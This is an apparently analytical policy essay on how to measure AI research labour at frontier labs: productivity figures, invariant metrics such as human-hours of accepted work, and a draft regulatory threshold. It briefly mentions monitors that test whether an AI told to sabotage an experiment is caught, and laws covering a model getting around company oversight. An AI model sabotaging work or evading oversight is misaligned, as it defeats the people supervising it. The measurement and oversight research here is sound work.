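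The figures on human help are the most direct evidence of what the intern can do. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at researchers' requests and to estimate how long a person would have needed. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This fits OpenAI's definition of an intern, which includes human direction, but it means that an agent-hour often requires some human time too. The classifier also leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the success rates may not represent all the work.

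### Code written by Claude

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebase, according to Anthropic. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given estimates of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code.

The share of code that AI writes is a weak measure of productivity. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day and now has Claude write the same number has gone from 0% to 100% without producing more. In October 2025, Redwood Research guessed that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of very low-value code.

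Output per engineer is more informative. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

The two figures are also not fully consistent. If engineers produced eight times as much code and Claude wrote 80% of it, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times an engineer's whole output in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to be writing 60% more code by hand than before. Anthropic notes that its method of attributing code has gaps, and that the lines not credited to Claude include automatically generated code, so Claude's true share is probably higher than 80%.

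Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken one person four years. Counting human hours replaced would therefore add 48 engineers to Anthropic's workforce for that month. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would not have hired 48 people to make them, and the fixes may have done little to speed up its research.

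### Staff estimates of their own productivity

In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. By October, staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model estimated a gain of about 12 times in informal Slack polls, according to The Indian Express. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

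Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and an individual gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier company survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's previous research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold.

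### Has the pace of progress doubled?

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report found that AI was making research significantly faster, but the company did not yet believe that the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Anthropic held that view until November 2026. It had set its own warning threshold at a doubling of speed.

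The estimates then rose quickly. Mowshowitz notes that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and Infobae reports 1.7 from the documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate of 1.9 was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Someone with access only to public models would have seen less acceleration than METR did.

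On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, which bases the decision on the company's overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, in documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had concluded that this model had not met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both judgements can be true, because the documentation covers a single model and the filing concerns where the research is heading.

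*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of 1.9 could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. According to Infobae, METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Unusually slow growth in those years would matter for the threshold, which compares today's pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. If that earlier pace was 20% faster than METR's baseline, a speed-up of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.6.

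METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025.

OpenAI disclosed a different measure of progress in November. Its *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that companies compare *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next token of unseen text. Lower perplexity means better predictions. On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. Perplexity does not depend on how a company organises or counts its agents. But it cannot show whether AI labour or more computing caused an improvement, and companies would have to test their models on the same text for a comparison.

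### How a large workforce can produce a modest speed-up

The figures seem to conflict, since one might expect a company with tens of thousands of agents and staff who feel 12 times as productive to progress much more than twice as fast.

Two limits from earlier sections narrow the gap. Greenblatt guesses an exponent of only 0.6 for the speed of the staff because chips for experiments are scarce, and AI 2027 attributes only about half of overall progress to algorithms.

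Anthropic is more pessimistic than Greenblatt about how much productivity gains speed up progress. By Redwood Research's reading, the company estimates that productivity would have to rise about 40-fold to double the overall pace of progress. Doubling the pace would require algorithms to improve three times as fast, which implies an exponent of about 0.3. The table shows both exponents.

| Staff work faster by | Overall pace, exponent 0.6 | Overall pace, exponent 0.3 |
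|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 times | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 12 times | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 40 times | 5.1 | 2.0 |

METR's figure of 1.9 falls between the two predictions for a 12-fold gain. If the exponent is 0.6 and AI caused all of the acceleration, that figure implies a gain of about 5.6-fold, so the staff's estimates would be about double the actual gain.

With the parallelisation penalty of 0.7 that Greenblatt uses, making everyone 5.6 times faster is equivalent to having about 12 times as many people. A hypothetical research staff of 2,000 would then match 24,000 people without AI. That is between the 9,000 and 90,000 that the two illustrative rates gave for Anthropic's agents, so a workforce on that scale is compatible with a pace that has not quite doubled.

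Agents also produce work faster than people can use it. Besides the bottleneck in code review, Anthropic describes a rapid increase in new ideas and tools, far more than it can pursue. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. It ran more experiments per researcher in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but it notes that its computing power had also grown significantly.

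Anthropic tested its models on one of the hard research tasks, choosing what to do next. It took 129 moments from real sessions where a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, and had its models suggest a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

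### Sceptics, alarm and the companies' own view

Ramez Naam's sceptical *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) finds that results on OpenAI's real research tasks are flat. OpenAI reports that agents' success rates on its researchers' requests generally rose between January and July, but the two findings may cover different tasks. Other sceptics could cite METR's lower estimates of 1.1 or 1.4, or the interviews in which Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

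Mowshowitz writes that a doubled pace is several months ahead of AI 2027's schedule and that a naive extrapolation would reach full self-improvement within a year. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

Anthropic argues that most AI progress is incremental, as researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and that Claude already excels at this work. By this argument, people who spend their time on the small remaining fraction can each direct far more work than before, even if Claude does not become good at choosing research directions. This is plausible for engineering, but Amdahl's law, which Anthropic cites for code review, limits the gain if the remaining fraction takes people as long as it always did.

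### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

Much of the disagreement arises because each company measures a different thing. Anthropic has urged other developers to publish measurements like its own, according to Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*. Companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI have information to share. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a risk assessment for which Google and Meta, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, gave METR non-public information, including how they use their models internally.

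Epoch AI has proposed a common list of the tasks involved in AI research. Its model is O*NET, a US government database that breaks hundreds of occupations down into tasks so that researchers can compare them. The list has six phases:

- *Decide* what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- *Design* research ideas and engineering specifications.
- *Build* code and datasets.
- *Run* training and tests, and keep the hardware working.
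- *Analyse* experiments, models and outside work.
- *Communicate* findings, feedback and decisions.

Suppose two companies each report that agents lead 26% of their research. At the first, agents write nearly all the code but do nothing else unaided. At the second, they lead about a quarter of the work in every phase, including deciding what to study. The second company is much closer to research without people, but only a breakdown by task would show this difference.

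OpenAI has used the list to classify the tokens its agents write. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. Token counts are a poor way to weight these categories, because an agent might write thousands of lines of code for an experiment but only a paragraph to recommend which experiment to run. Planning could therefore have a large influence on what the company does despite its small share of tokens.

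OpenAI uses Epoch AI's task list without its automation levels, and Anthropic's headline figure uses the levels without a breakdown by task. A company could combine the two approaches by reporting, for each task, the level of automation and the hours people still spend on it. Those hours are probably the best way to weight the tasks, because they show where the bottlenecks are.

The list alone would not make the figures comparable. Companies would also need a shared way to rate tasks, since Anthropic's models and OpenAI's classifier might place the same piece of work at different levels. The tasks researchers do will also change. One OpenAI team that used to help researchers fix their experiments has stopped holding help sessions because agents now do much of that troubleshooting. If analysts dropped such tasks from the list once people stopped doing them, the measured share of automated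 work would fall even as automation advanced.

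## Which measure stays the same when the same work is reorganised?

Even if every company rated its research against the same list of tasks, a government would still need to measure how much work the agents do in total. Companies often reorganise their agents, so this measure is useful only if it is *invariant*, meaning it stays the same when a company divides the same work among more, fewer or faster agents.

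A good measure should not move when:

- a company splits tasks among several agents or merges them
- its agents run faster
- its sessions sit idle
- a better model needs fewer tokens for the same task.

The measure should also change when the agents do more or better research. Otherwise, the number of desks in the company's office would qualify, since it stays the same when the agents' work is reorganised.

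### Eight measures of one laboratory

The example laboratory finishes 6,000 tasks a day, and each takes one agent four hours. Suppose a person would need eight hours for each task and reviewers accept 60% of the results. The table shows how eight measures respond when the laboratory makes one change and keeps everything else the same. A value of 1 means the measure does not change, and 2 means it doubles.

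| Measure | Five subagents per task | Agents twice as fast | Sessions open through 12-hour experiments | Model needs half the tokens | Twice as many tasks | 90% of results accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent instances | 1.2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Agents launched | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent-hours | 1.2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Computing spent on internal agents | 1 | 1 or more | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
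| Spending on internal agents | 1 | 1 or more | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Human-hours of accepted work | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Measured speed-up of research | about 1 | about 1 | 1 | 1 | above 1 | above 1 |

A good measure would equal 1 in the first four columns of numbers, where the laboratory does the same research, and more than 1 in the last two, where it does more or better research. Only human-hours of accepted work and the measured speed-up meet both conditions. The figures assume that agents spend no time on tools, that subagents add no extra work, and that the laboratory leaves any chips it saves unused.

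Concurrent instances and agent-hours have identical rows because the agent-hours in a day are the average number of open instances multiplied by 24. Counting only the hours when agents are working would change the 1.2 and the 4 to 1, but the total would still halve if the agents ran twice as fast or the model needed half the tokens.

When the same work is reorganised, the number of agents launched changes only if the laboratory uses subagents. Counting top-level tasks would remove that problem, but tasks differ too much in size for a simple count. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) gives the example of a developer who makes ten code changes in a day with Claude's help, nine of them minor documentation updates and one a critical infrastructure change.

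Tokens, computing and spending change less when the same work is reorganised, because an idle session uses almost none of them. They would still change somewhat. Agents that work in teams spend tokens on coordination, and faster agents need smaller batches, so they use more chips for the same number of tokens. Spending also depends on the price of chips and on whether the company values its own computing at cost or at the price customers pay.

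The main weakness of all three measures is that they fall when models become more efficient. If a company used the saved chips to do more research, the measures would stay the same while its output grew. Token use can also rise with quality. R&D World reports that Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, scored 52.6% on a scientific research benchmark, compared with 24.7% for its predecessor, but used more tokens.

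### Human-hours of accepted work

The laboratory's accepted work, expressed in the time that people would have needed for it, is:

human-hours of accepted work = tasks finished × share accepted × hours a person would need for each

If agents attempt 6,000 tasks a day, 60% are accepted, and each accepted task represents eight hours of human work, the total is 28,800 human-hours a day, or 3,600 person-days. Because agents also work at weekends, this equals the work of about 6,600 full-time employees who each work 200 days a year. The formula doesn't count agents, tokens or chips, so the result is the same whether the laboratory has 200 sessions open or 4,000.

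Repeated attempts change the total human-hours only if they produce more usable results. If the laboratory made three attempts at each task and each had an independent 60% chance of success, at least one would succeed on about 94% of tasks. Human-hours would rise by 56%, while the number of agents and the number of tokens would triple. The real gain would probably be smaller, because copies of the same model tend to fail on the same tasks.

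Human-hours do not show how quickly each result arrives, so a company could publish its typical time per task alongside the total. They also do not reflect the choice of experiments. If the laboratory's agents got better at picking experiments, and researchers learned twice as much from them, the total would stay at 28,800.

A measure that stays the same when work is reorganised requires more judgement than a count of agents or tokens, which can be taken straight from a log. Someone has to estimate how long a person would have taken, judge which results are good enough, and decide how to treat work that no person would have commissioned.

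### How accurate are estimates of human time?

Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks from JIRA, a system that teams use to track their work. Each task had a record of how long developers had expected it to take and how long it actually took. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only each task's title and description, while the developers knew the code.

| | Rank correlation with actual time | Correlation on a logarithmic scale |
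|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude, shown ten examples with their times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement. Claude ranked tasks from short to long nearly as well as the developers did, but was worse at estimating how much longer one task was than another. Squaring the logarithmic correlations shows that Claude's estimates explained about 21% of the variation in actual times and the developers' about 45%.

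Claude's estimates were much more consistent than accurate. When Anthropic reworded the question for the same 1,800 conversations, the estimates correlated at 0.89 to 0.93. Repeating the measurement would therefore give similar answers, but they could all be wrong in the same way.

Random errors mostly cancel in a total over thousands of tasks. If each estimate is typically off by a factor of 2.5 but the estimates are right on average, the total over 3,600 accepted tasks is off by about 2%. Systematic errors do not cancel, and Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. Suppose it estimates one-hour tasks at two hours and 16-hour tasks at eight. If a laboratory moved all its agents from the short tasks to the long ones, the work in each task would grow 16-fold, but the estimate would grow only fourfold.

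METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) comes closest to measuring human-hours of accepted work. It covers 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven METR technical staff produced in January 2026. One OpenAI model shortened the long transcripts, and another, GPT-5, estimated how long an experienced software engineer would have needed to produce the successful output without AI.

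The instructions to GPT-5 gave no credit for failed or abandoned work. They also gave none for setting up agents and subagents, because an engineer working alone would not have to do that. A user who splits a task among five subagents therefore gets no more credit than one who gives it to a single agent.

METR compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 by its own staff. The two sets differed by a factor of two to three on average, and their correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.83. This looks better than Anthropic's result, but GPT-5 had seen the finished work, and METR compared its estimates with people's estimates instead of recorded times. The comparison would not reveal a misconception that the staff and GPT-5 shared.

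In most of the 34 cases, GPT-5's estimate was longer than the human one. METR suggests several reasons. GPT-5 tended to assume that a task had succeeded if the user left without complaining. It judged each transcript separately, so when a user repeated a failed task in a new session, it could credit both sessions. Staff also usually do work they specialise in, which they finish faster than a typical experienced engineer would.

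People's own estimates are not reliable either. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the summary of a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%.

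The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is poor evidence of how much current agents help. It is better evidence of how well developers judge that help. The human-hours measure depends on how long a task would have taken without AI, which a developer who used AI cannot observe.

A company could correct its estimates by having engineers do a random sample of tasks without AI. Doing fifty of the laboratory's tasks this way each month would take 400 hours, or the time of about two and a half people, which is a small commitment for a laboratory of this size. The sample would have to include long tasks, where the estimates are probably worst, and the engineers would have to be willing to work without tools they use every day. METR notes that such studies are becoming more expensive because people give up more and more by working without AI.

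### Which results count as accepted?

For *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) had Claude judge whether it had succeeded in about a million conversations from November 2025 and a similar number of requests from customers' software. Claude rated 67% of the conversations successful, but only 49% of the requests. The tasks in the conversations would also have taken a person longer, 3.1 hours on average compared with 1.7 hours for the requests.

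Part of the gap may arise because users can correct mistakes during a conversation. Appel and colleagues could also see only single exchanges from customers' software, some of them from the middle of a longer session. They call their measures directionally accurate but not exact. When they tested ways of judging success, asking Claude a simple question matched human ratings better than asking a detailed one.

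Longer tasks fail more often, so a company that multiplied its total hours by one average success rate would overstate its accepted work. On requests from customers' software, success fell from about 60% for tasks under an hour to about 45% for tasks over five hours, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Suppose half the tasks take a person one hour and succeed 60% of the time, and the other half take eight hours and succeed 45% of the time. Multiplying the average length by the average success rate gives 2.36 hours per task, but the accepted work is 2.1 hours per task.

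Human review is more trustworthy than Claude's verdict on its own work, but it takes time. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes per result, checking all 6,000 would take 1,500 hours a day, or nearly 190 people working full time. Checking a random sample of 300 would take 75 hours. If reviewers accepted 60% of the sample, the laboratory could be fairly confident that the true share was between about 54% and 66%, or between 26,000 and 31,500 human-hours of accepted work.

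Sampling does not settle what reviewers should accept. A hurried reviewer may approve working code that nobody will use, and a company could raise its total by lowering its standards. A stricter rule would count a result only if researchers still use it a month later, which would delay the figure by a month. AI reviewers would save time, but they may have the same blind spots as the agents they check. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges this risk in its own index, along with the lack of standard methods across the industry.

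### Work that nobody would have commissioned

Agents make some work so easy that people request things they would never have done themselves. In a survey that METR cites, Anthropic's staff said this was true of 27% of their work with Claude. One METR employee put 3.5 of eight code changes in this category, and these made up about 47% of the estimated human time for all eight.

If 27% of the example laboratory's accepted hours were for such work, leaving them out would cut the total from 28,800 to about 21,000. At 47%, the total would be about 15,300. So this choice could nearly halve the measured workforce even if the time estimates were correct.

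Neither total is correct on its own. METR describes many of these tasks as time-consuming but low in value, such as building tools that would be nice to have, so counting them at full human time exaggerates the agents' contribution. But some of the extra work in a research laboratory may be experiments that researchers wanted to run but never had time for, which could be among the most useful things agents do. A company could publish the total both with and without this work, based on researchers' answers about whether they would otherwise have had someone do it.

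METR's data also give some support for counting agents. The employee whose AI-assisted work saved the most time had at least 2.74 agents running on average, including subagents, while the others had between 1.07 and 1.57. Within a small team using the same software in the same month, more agents were associated with more work. METR cannot tell whether the extra agents caused the gain, and the extra tasks may have been less valuable. A comparison between companies, or over a year of software changes, would be much less reliable.

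### The measured speed-up of research

A speed-up compares the pace of progress with an earlier pace, as METR did with benchmark scores at Anthropic. Rearranging a company's agents does not change it unless results arrive sooner. It may then rise slightly, but that would be a real gain. It is also the only one of the eight measures that would rise if agents merely chose better experiments.

Its main drawback is that it takes a long time to measure and is still imprecise. METR had a year of scores from after October 2025 and 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff. According to Infobae, METR concluded overall that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. A government that wanted to act once progress had doubled could not tell from this range whether it had. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's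 research but said it was hard to know exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat.

Forecasts of the speed-up have also been unreliable. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

A speed-up can also come from something other than AI labour. A company that buys more chips for experiments might progress faster even if its agents do no more work, so an analyst has to separate the causes afterwards, as METR tried to do for Anthropic.

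Human-hours and the speed-up therefore cannot replace each other. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours a day coding with an agent, four times faster than before, and four hours in meetings. The coding would have taken 16 hours without the agent, but the whole day's work is only 2.5 times what it was. Estimating a company's pace of progress from one person's output is harder still. Redwood Research guesses that staff would have to work five times faster to double overall progress, and understands the AI Futures Project's model to require about eight times faster.

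### The metrics that GovAI proposed

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan and colleagues, Centre for the Governance of AI, March 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking automated AI research. Four concern only oversight, such as how often monitors catch an AI system that was told to sabotage an experiment. The other ten bear on how much of the research AI does. None of these ten counts agents, so leaving sessions open would not change them.

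Chan and colleagues did not design the metrics to pass a test of invariance. The table gives a judgement on each.

| Metric | Unaffected by reorganising agents or using fewer tokens? | Moves with more or better research? |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on tests of research tasks | Yes | No, it shows ability, not the amount of work |
| People, AI and mixed teams compared on the same tasks | Yes | No, for the same reason |
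| Computing needed to reach a given level of performance | Yes | Yes, after a delay |
| Staff estimates of their productivity | Mostly | Yes, but inaccurately |
| AI involvement in major decisions | Yes | Only for those decisions |
| How researchers spend their time | Mostly | Partly |
| Number and performance of human researchers | Yes | Weakly |
| How the company divides its computing | No | With more research, not better |
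| Capital share of research spending | No | Weakly |
| What AI systems may do without approval | Yes | No |

The *capital share* is the percentage of research spending that goes to computing. Chan and colleagues expect it to rise as AI takes over work from people. Suppose a company spends $300 million on research staff and $700 million on computing, of which $100 million runs agents. Its capital share is 70%. If its agents do twice as much work, the share rises to 73%. If instead a better model lets them do the same work with half the tokens, the share falls to 68%. An extra $400 million training run would raise it to 79% without any change in the agents' work. In this example, the metric responds more strongly to training than to the automation it is meant to track.

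The distribution of computing, which shows how much goes to internal agents, is a more direct measure. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it would shift if an efficiency breakthrough reduced the computing needed for the same activity.

To measure researcher time allocation, software on employees' computers would record how they divide their day among activities such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI output. A shift from writing code to directing agents would be strong evidence of automation, however the laboratory organises the agents. But the laboratory could double its agents' output while its staff divided their time as before. The metric also misses time spent thinking away from the computer and does not show how demanding the work is.

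Computing efficiency, the yearly reduction in the computing needed to reach a fixed score, comes closest to staying the same when the same work is reorganised. It improves when research succeeds, whoever or whatever did the research. It has the same weakness as the measured speed-up, because larger training runs or better data could also explain a gain. It also misses progress beyond the best existing score. The metric would show steady improvement if reaching 50% on a test took less computing every year, even if the best score stayed at 75%.

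Comparing people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks could show how long the work takes people, which is needed to calculate human-hours of accepted work, but it does not measure the size of a workforce. These comparisons need skilled participants, and Chan and colleagues rate them as only moderately feasible. They rate the capital share as highly feasible because companies already have the accounts, and they recommend that governments develop confidential reporting of the capital share and the distribution of computing. These are sensible places to start, but they are also the two metrics that change when a model becomes more efficient.

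Chan and colleagues recommend combining the metrics, because no single one tracks automation perfectly. They also warn that if progress is held back by a single activity that people still do, automating it could speed up research dramatically but barely change the metrics. Human-hours of accepted work have the same problem. Suppose the laboratory's staff still spend 100 hours a day choosing what to study, and agents then take over that work and do it just as well. The total would rise from 28,800 to 28,900, or about 0.3%, although the laboratory would no longer need people to set its direction. A record of how researchers spend their time would show the change clearly, because the time they spend choosing what to study would fall from 100 hours a day to none.

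## How could a government write and check a threshold based on these measures?

A government that set a numerical threshold for AI research labour would probably be the first to do so. Neither of the two US state laws covering the most advanced AI models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, sets a threshold in agents or researcher-equivalents. The European Union's code of practice does not include one among its suggested triggers for extra testing. Published descriptions of the federal bills of late 2026 do not mention one either, although the detailed provisions could contain one.

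### What current rules require

Both state laws apply to *frontier models*, meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these companies to publish a framework explaining how they define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but leaves the thresholds to them. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

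California companies also have duties covering the models they use themselves. The framework must cover the risks of internal use, including a model getting around the company's oversight, and the company must review its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of these risks. This reporting duty is the same whether a company has 20 research agents or 200,000. The company must publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others, so a model used only internally never requires one.

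New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of California's duties, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) confirms that the governor has signed the final version. Two differences from California's law matter for a workforce threshold. A new state office must agree to any reporting schedule other than every three months, and it may consider additional reporting requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency". This power looks broad enough for the office to ask for figures on AI research labour without a new law, although a company might dispute that in court.

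Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to quick evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points that they choose and justify. The suggested triggers include "inference compute", so a company could commit to an evaluation when its research agents reach a given amount of computing. The code also lists the ability to automate AI research and the ease of running a model in parallel as possible sources of risk, but sets no number for either. Toner and colleagues warn that the EU's AI Act may not apply to models that companies use internally outside the EU.

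Congress was still considering several approaches in December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework adds continuous testing and independent audits, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. All of these proposals regulate models, but a workforce of agents could become dangerous through its size even if no single model failed an evaluation.

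Mehr News Agency's *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, relaying Reuters and Politico, reports a bill under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to stop a model, and no agency could suspend a company's internal use on its own authority. Under such a law, a threshold could warn officials but would not let them act on their own. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's overview, predicts that the new Democratic majorities will press for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under a divided government.

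### The thresholds companies set for themselves

Companies define their thresholds for AI research by its effect on progress or by what a model can do, and Chan and colleagues quote several of them. Anthropic's 2026 policy has a threshold of compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". A model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework if, compared with how the company's researchers worked in 2024, it helps them as much as giving each of them "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would. Google DeepMind's framework recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development.

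OpenAI's wording comes closest to a threshold in researcher-equivalents, because it amounts to one research engineer for each researcher. In August 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of its research staff. If an hour of agent work were worth about 20 minutes of a mid-career engineer's time, the agents would supply one assistant per researcher. Nobody has published the value of an agent-hour, so this does not show that OpenAI has reached the threshold. The threshold also rises with staff size, so a company that doubled its researchers would need twice as much AI labour to cross it.

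Anthropic's threshold doesn't depend on how the company organises its agents, but it does depend on which years are used for comparison. Cotra's later description of the threshold replaces progress between 2018 and 2024 with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Suppose a benchmark index rose by 10 points a year on average between 2018 and 2024, and by 12 points a year in its fastest sustained stretch. Doubling the average would take 20 points a year, and doubling the fastest rate would take 24. A company at 22 points a year would have crossed the threshold based on the average but not the one based on the fastest rate.

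### A draft threshold

The following rule uses the previous section's measure, human-hours of accepted work. The wording and all the numbers are illustrative.

1. *AI research labour* is the time people would have needed to produce the AI research results that AI systems produced for the developer and that reviewers accept. The developer states it in full-time equivalents of 1,600 hours a year.
2. One task is a request from a person and everything that AI systems do to fulfil it. If no person made a request, a task is all the work leading to one recorded result. Repeated attempts count once.
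3. The developer counts work that affiliates, contractors or anyone else did for it, on any computer.
4. The figure is an average over the latest 28 days. The developer updates it every week.
5. The reference human is a research engineer with median experience in the relevant field, working with the tools of January 2024 and without generative AI.
6. Each quarter, engineers complete a random sample of at least 150 tasks without AI, and the developer corrects its time estimates to match. Only the agency may change the method, at most once a year. For three months after a change, the developer reports figures from both methods.
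7. The developer reports a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true figure.
8. The developer notifies the agency within 14 days if any part of the range exceeds 5,000 full-time equivalents, or if its research is progressing at more than 1.5 times the pace from before AI contributed much.
9. If the whole range exceeds 5,000 and the pace also exceeds 1.5 times, the developer may not expand its AI research labour until it has given the agency an assessment of the risks.

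Clause 1 uses an amount of finished work as the unit, so a company cannot change the figure by running fewer or faster agents. Clause 2 defines what counts as one task. Without the rule on repeated attempts, a laboratory that tried every task three times could appear to have three times the workforce. The rule for work without a request is included because agents may increasingly assign work to themselves.

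The averaging period in clause 4 is a compromise between speed and stability. If AI research labour doubles every three months, a 28-day average crosses any given level about two weeks after the labour itself does, and a 91-day average about six weeks after. But the shorter average reacts more to temporary bursts. One week of work at three times the normal rate raises a 28-day average by 50% and a 91-day average by only 15%.

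The figure depends on the reference human in clause 5. AI 2027's definition of a superhuman coder uses the company's best engineer. If that person works twice as fast as a median engineer, the same AI work counts as half as many people as it would if measured against the median. Fixing the date of the tools also affects the figure, because engineers who have used agents for years may become slower without them, which would make the same AI work look larger every year.

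Clause 6 covers the conversion rate, here the time a person would need for each kind of task. A fixed number of tokens per hour would go out of date within months. A developer that could revise its own method could lower its figure as it neared the threshold, and a legislature would probably act too slowly. Giving an agency the power to update the method has a precedent in California, where the Department of Technology must review the law's main definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes. One of its criteria is whether outsiders can verify whom the law covers. Toner and colleagues give another reason to keep the method out of the statute. Outdated legal requirements can stop the information that companies share from changing as understanding improves.

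The level of 5,000 in clause 8 depends on how much labour it takes to speed up research, which is disputed. Redwood Research guesses that a fivefold labour speed-up would double progress. With a parallelisation exponent of 0.7, that speed-up is equivalent to about ten times as many people, or 5,000 at a company with 500 human researchers. If doubling progress took a 40-fold speed-up, which is how Redwood Research understands Anthropic's estimate, the level would be about 97,000. The lower level would give an earlier warning but more false alarms.

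The second measure in clauses 8 and 9 is the pace of progress. Either measure alone triggers only a notice, and restricting the developer requires both. The limit is 1.5 times rather than 2 because a change of pace becomes visible only after months of results.

### The example laboratory under the draft

The previous section's calculation puts the example laboratory at about 6,600 full-time equivalents of AI research labour, above the draft's level of 5,000. Whether clause 9 applies depends partly on the range around the 6,600 figure.

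The width of the range depends mainly on how many tasks people repeat without AI. If each time estimate is typically off by a factor of 2.5, the correction is uncertain by about 32% with a sample of 50 tasks and 18% with 150. Estimating the share of finished results that are accepted from a check of 300 adds about 9%. The combined range is 4,400 to 8,700 with 50 timed tasks and 5,200 to 7,900 with 150, so only the larger sample puts the whole range above 5,000.

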